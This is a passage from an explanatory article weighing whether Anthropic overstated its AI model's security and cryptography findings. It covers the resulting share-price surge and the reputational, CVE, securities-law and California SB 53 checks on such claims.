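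Despite the embarrassment, AI could still be useful for proving new results. Lean has since verified some AI-assisted proofs of Erdős problems, and OpenAI has published a Lean theorem about the hardness of a lattice problem. But Lean doesn't check whether a result is new, so someone still has to search the literature.

Some claims about security have held up well. HAWK's designers confirmed Anthropic's attack within a day of its publication. By November, outside firms had confirmed thousands of real flaws from Anthropic's scans, though the company's dashboard doesn't credit all of them to Mythos. In April, critics could reasonably doubt that Mythos had found that many. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out long attacks on simulated networks. A projection from a weak sample can still be roughly right, so finding a flaw in the argument shows only that the question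 is open.

### Was the cryptography news a publicity stunt?

Walsh, who has worked in cybersecurity for many years, published his criticism of Anthropic on 1 December, the morning after the company released its lattice papers. He compared it to someone who phones in a bomb threat, makes everyone respond, and then announces that there is no bomb. Security staff had to drop other work to answer questions from customers, partners and journalists. Walsh believes employees of Anthropic and OpenAI know how much damage their ominous, vague statements do, and he calls their actions "nefarious".

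Walsh also lists the groups he thinks benefit from such scares. Investors see share prices rise, security vendors get frightened customers, news outlets get readers, and governments get more opportunities for surveillance. Most of these groups probably benefit from some scares, but that doesn't show that any of them started this one. He says he isn't qualified to judge advanced cryptographic research.

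The main argument in Anthropic's defence is that the most frightening claim, a rumour about RSA, didn't come from the company. The rumour spread on X with Elon Musk's help, according to Tangermann's *Anthropic Preparing Announcement About Its Encryption Discovery* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s cryptography result is real but theoretical, cryptographers say* (2026) reports that Kobeissi dismissed it as "silly". Ryan notes that the paper also stated its own limits. Otto writes in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (2026) that the company had shared drafts with the US government and independent cryptographers two weeks earlier. A company planning a hoax would be unlikely to give experts that much time to expose it.

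Anthropic's employees helped to start the rumours. A German finance site reported on the Monday morning that a cryptic post by one of the company's security engineers had prompted speculation (*Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind*, 2026). The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* includes vague posts by employees among the clues that people had been piecing together. Weis may well not have meant his post as an announcement, but it had the same effect as one.

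Anthropic also benefited from the episode. Its shares had gone on sale at $83 and fallen into the $70s. They reached $107 on Monday 30 November, up 36 percent in five days, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It’s Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*. If investors were buying only because they thought Anthropic could break RSA, the price should have dropped once the papers came out. It was holding up on Tuesday morning, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reports that it reached a record $123.18 on Thursday. The attention may have helped Anthropic more than the details did, though Tangermann says other factors were also at work.

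It looks bad that Anthropic made no public comment on the rumours while its shares were climbing. A short denial at the weekend would have calmed many people, and might have saved Germany's cybersecurity agency from looking into the RSA claim. But Anthropic probably had something else to hide. ABC News reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had found their undisclosed weaknesses "in recent months", so Anthropic very likely knew about its own by then. It couldn't truthfully say that its models had found nothing wrong with cryptography in use. If it had denied only the RSA claim, people would have asked why it didn't also rule out elliptic curves.

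The government's notices came out the day after Walsh's article, and they make his comparison look premature. The Guardian had reported on 28 November that AI labs were withholding important cryptographic findings, and that part of the story was true. Rumours wrongly connected it with the lattice papers, and nobody has confirmed that the secret findings involve RSA. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, argues that the lattice result is no immediate threat but is too important to dismiss, which seems fairer than Walsh's verdict. Walsh is right that vague warnings waste other people's time, but he has no evidence that Anthropic set out to cause a panic.

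### What stops a company from overstating?

Reputation is the quickest restraint once experts can see the evidence. Weil deleted his post soon after Bloom objected, and MIT withdrew its paper once researchers criticized it publicly. Reputation works poorly while the details are secret, because experts can't contradict a claim without knowing which algorithm it concerns. It also depends on someone checking the evidence, and Siegel and colleagues' paper was public for months before its critics spoke up.

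The organisations that issue CVE records can correct claims about individual flaws by refusing a request for an identifier, rejecting a record that turns out to be wrong, or marking it as disputed. But the issuer is often the software's own supplier, which has a reason to play a flaw down. Issuers don't investigate whether a model really found a flaw, or audit a company's claim to have found thousands. They also can't reject a finding that doesn't have a CVE record yet.

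Securities law can apply to a blog post as well as a prospectus. Rule 10b-5, the main American anti-fraud rule, forbids false statements of important facts in connection with buying or selling shares, as well as statements that mislead by omission. An investor who sues has to show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. That would be hard to show for a claim to have found "thousands of serious vulnerabilities" if the company had published its method and believed its projection. Courts also tend to dismiss vague boasts as sales talk. A company would be at much greater legal risk if it published a specific total knowing that most of the findings in it were false.

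The rules are stricter for the documents a company files to sell shares. If a registration statement contains an important falsehood, investors who bought the shares can generally sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that this changes the value of Anthropic's warnings, because talking about catastrophe used to carry little risk for the company and helped its brand, while its prospectus describes the risks under threat of liability.

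The risk warnings in a company's securities filing don't help much in judging its claims about vulnerabilities. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from investors who might later complain that they weren't warned, so they have reason to list too many. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them. That admission describes a risk to the business and isn't evidence of how many flaws Mythos found or how serious they were. The regulator hasn't checked the rest of the filing either. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

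The prospectus also counts slightly against the theory that Anthropic exaggerates danger to attract investors. Mowshowitz, who read it closely, thinks it plays the danger down "quite a lot" to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. The prospectus would have been the obvious place to emphasize danger if doing so helped sell shares.

American law doesn't generally require a company to correct a rumour that somebody else started. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, advises companies that it may sometimes be appropriate to deny false rumours that affect the share price. The RSA story seems to qualify, but the guidance leaves the company a lot of discretion, and Anthropic had a secret that made any denial awkward.

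California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

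Most claims about vulnerabilities fall outside that definition. A company that exaggerates the number of bugs its model has found is making a claim about the model's skill. Even a false claim that the model could help criminals break into hospitals might not count if people would be directing the attack. The law would be more relevant if a developer falsely claimed that its model could take down a power grid by itself, or falsely denied it. The law also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, which would probably cover an honest projection from a poor sample. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is small compared with the $65 billion Anthropic raised in May.
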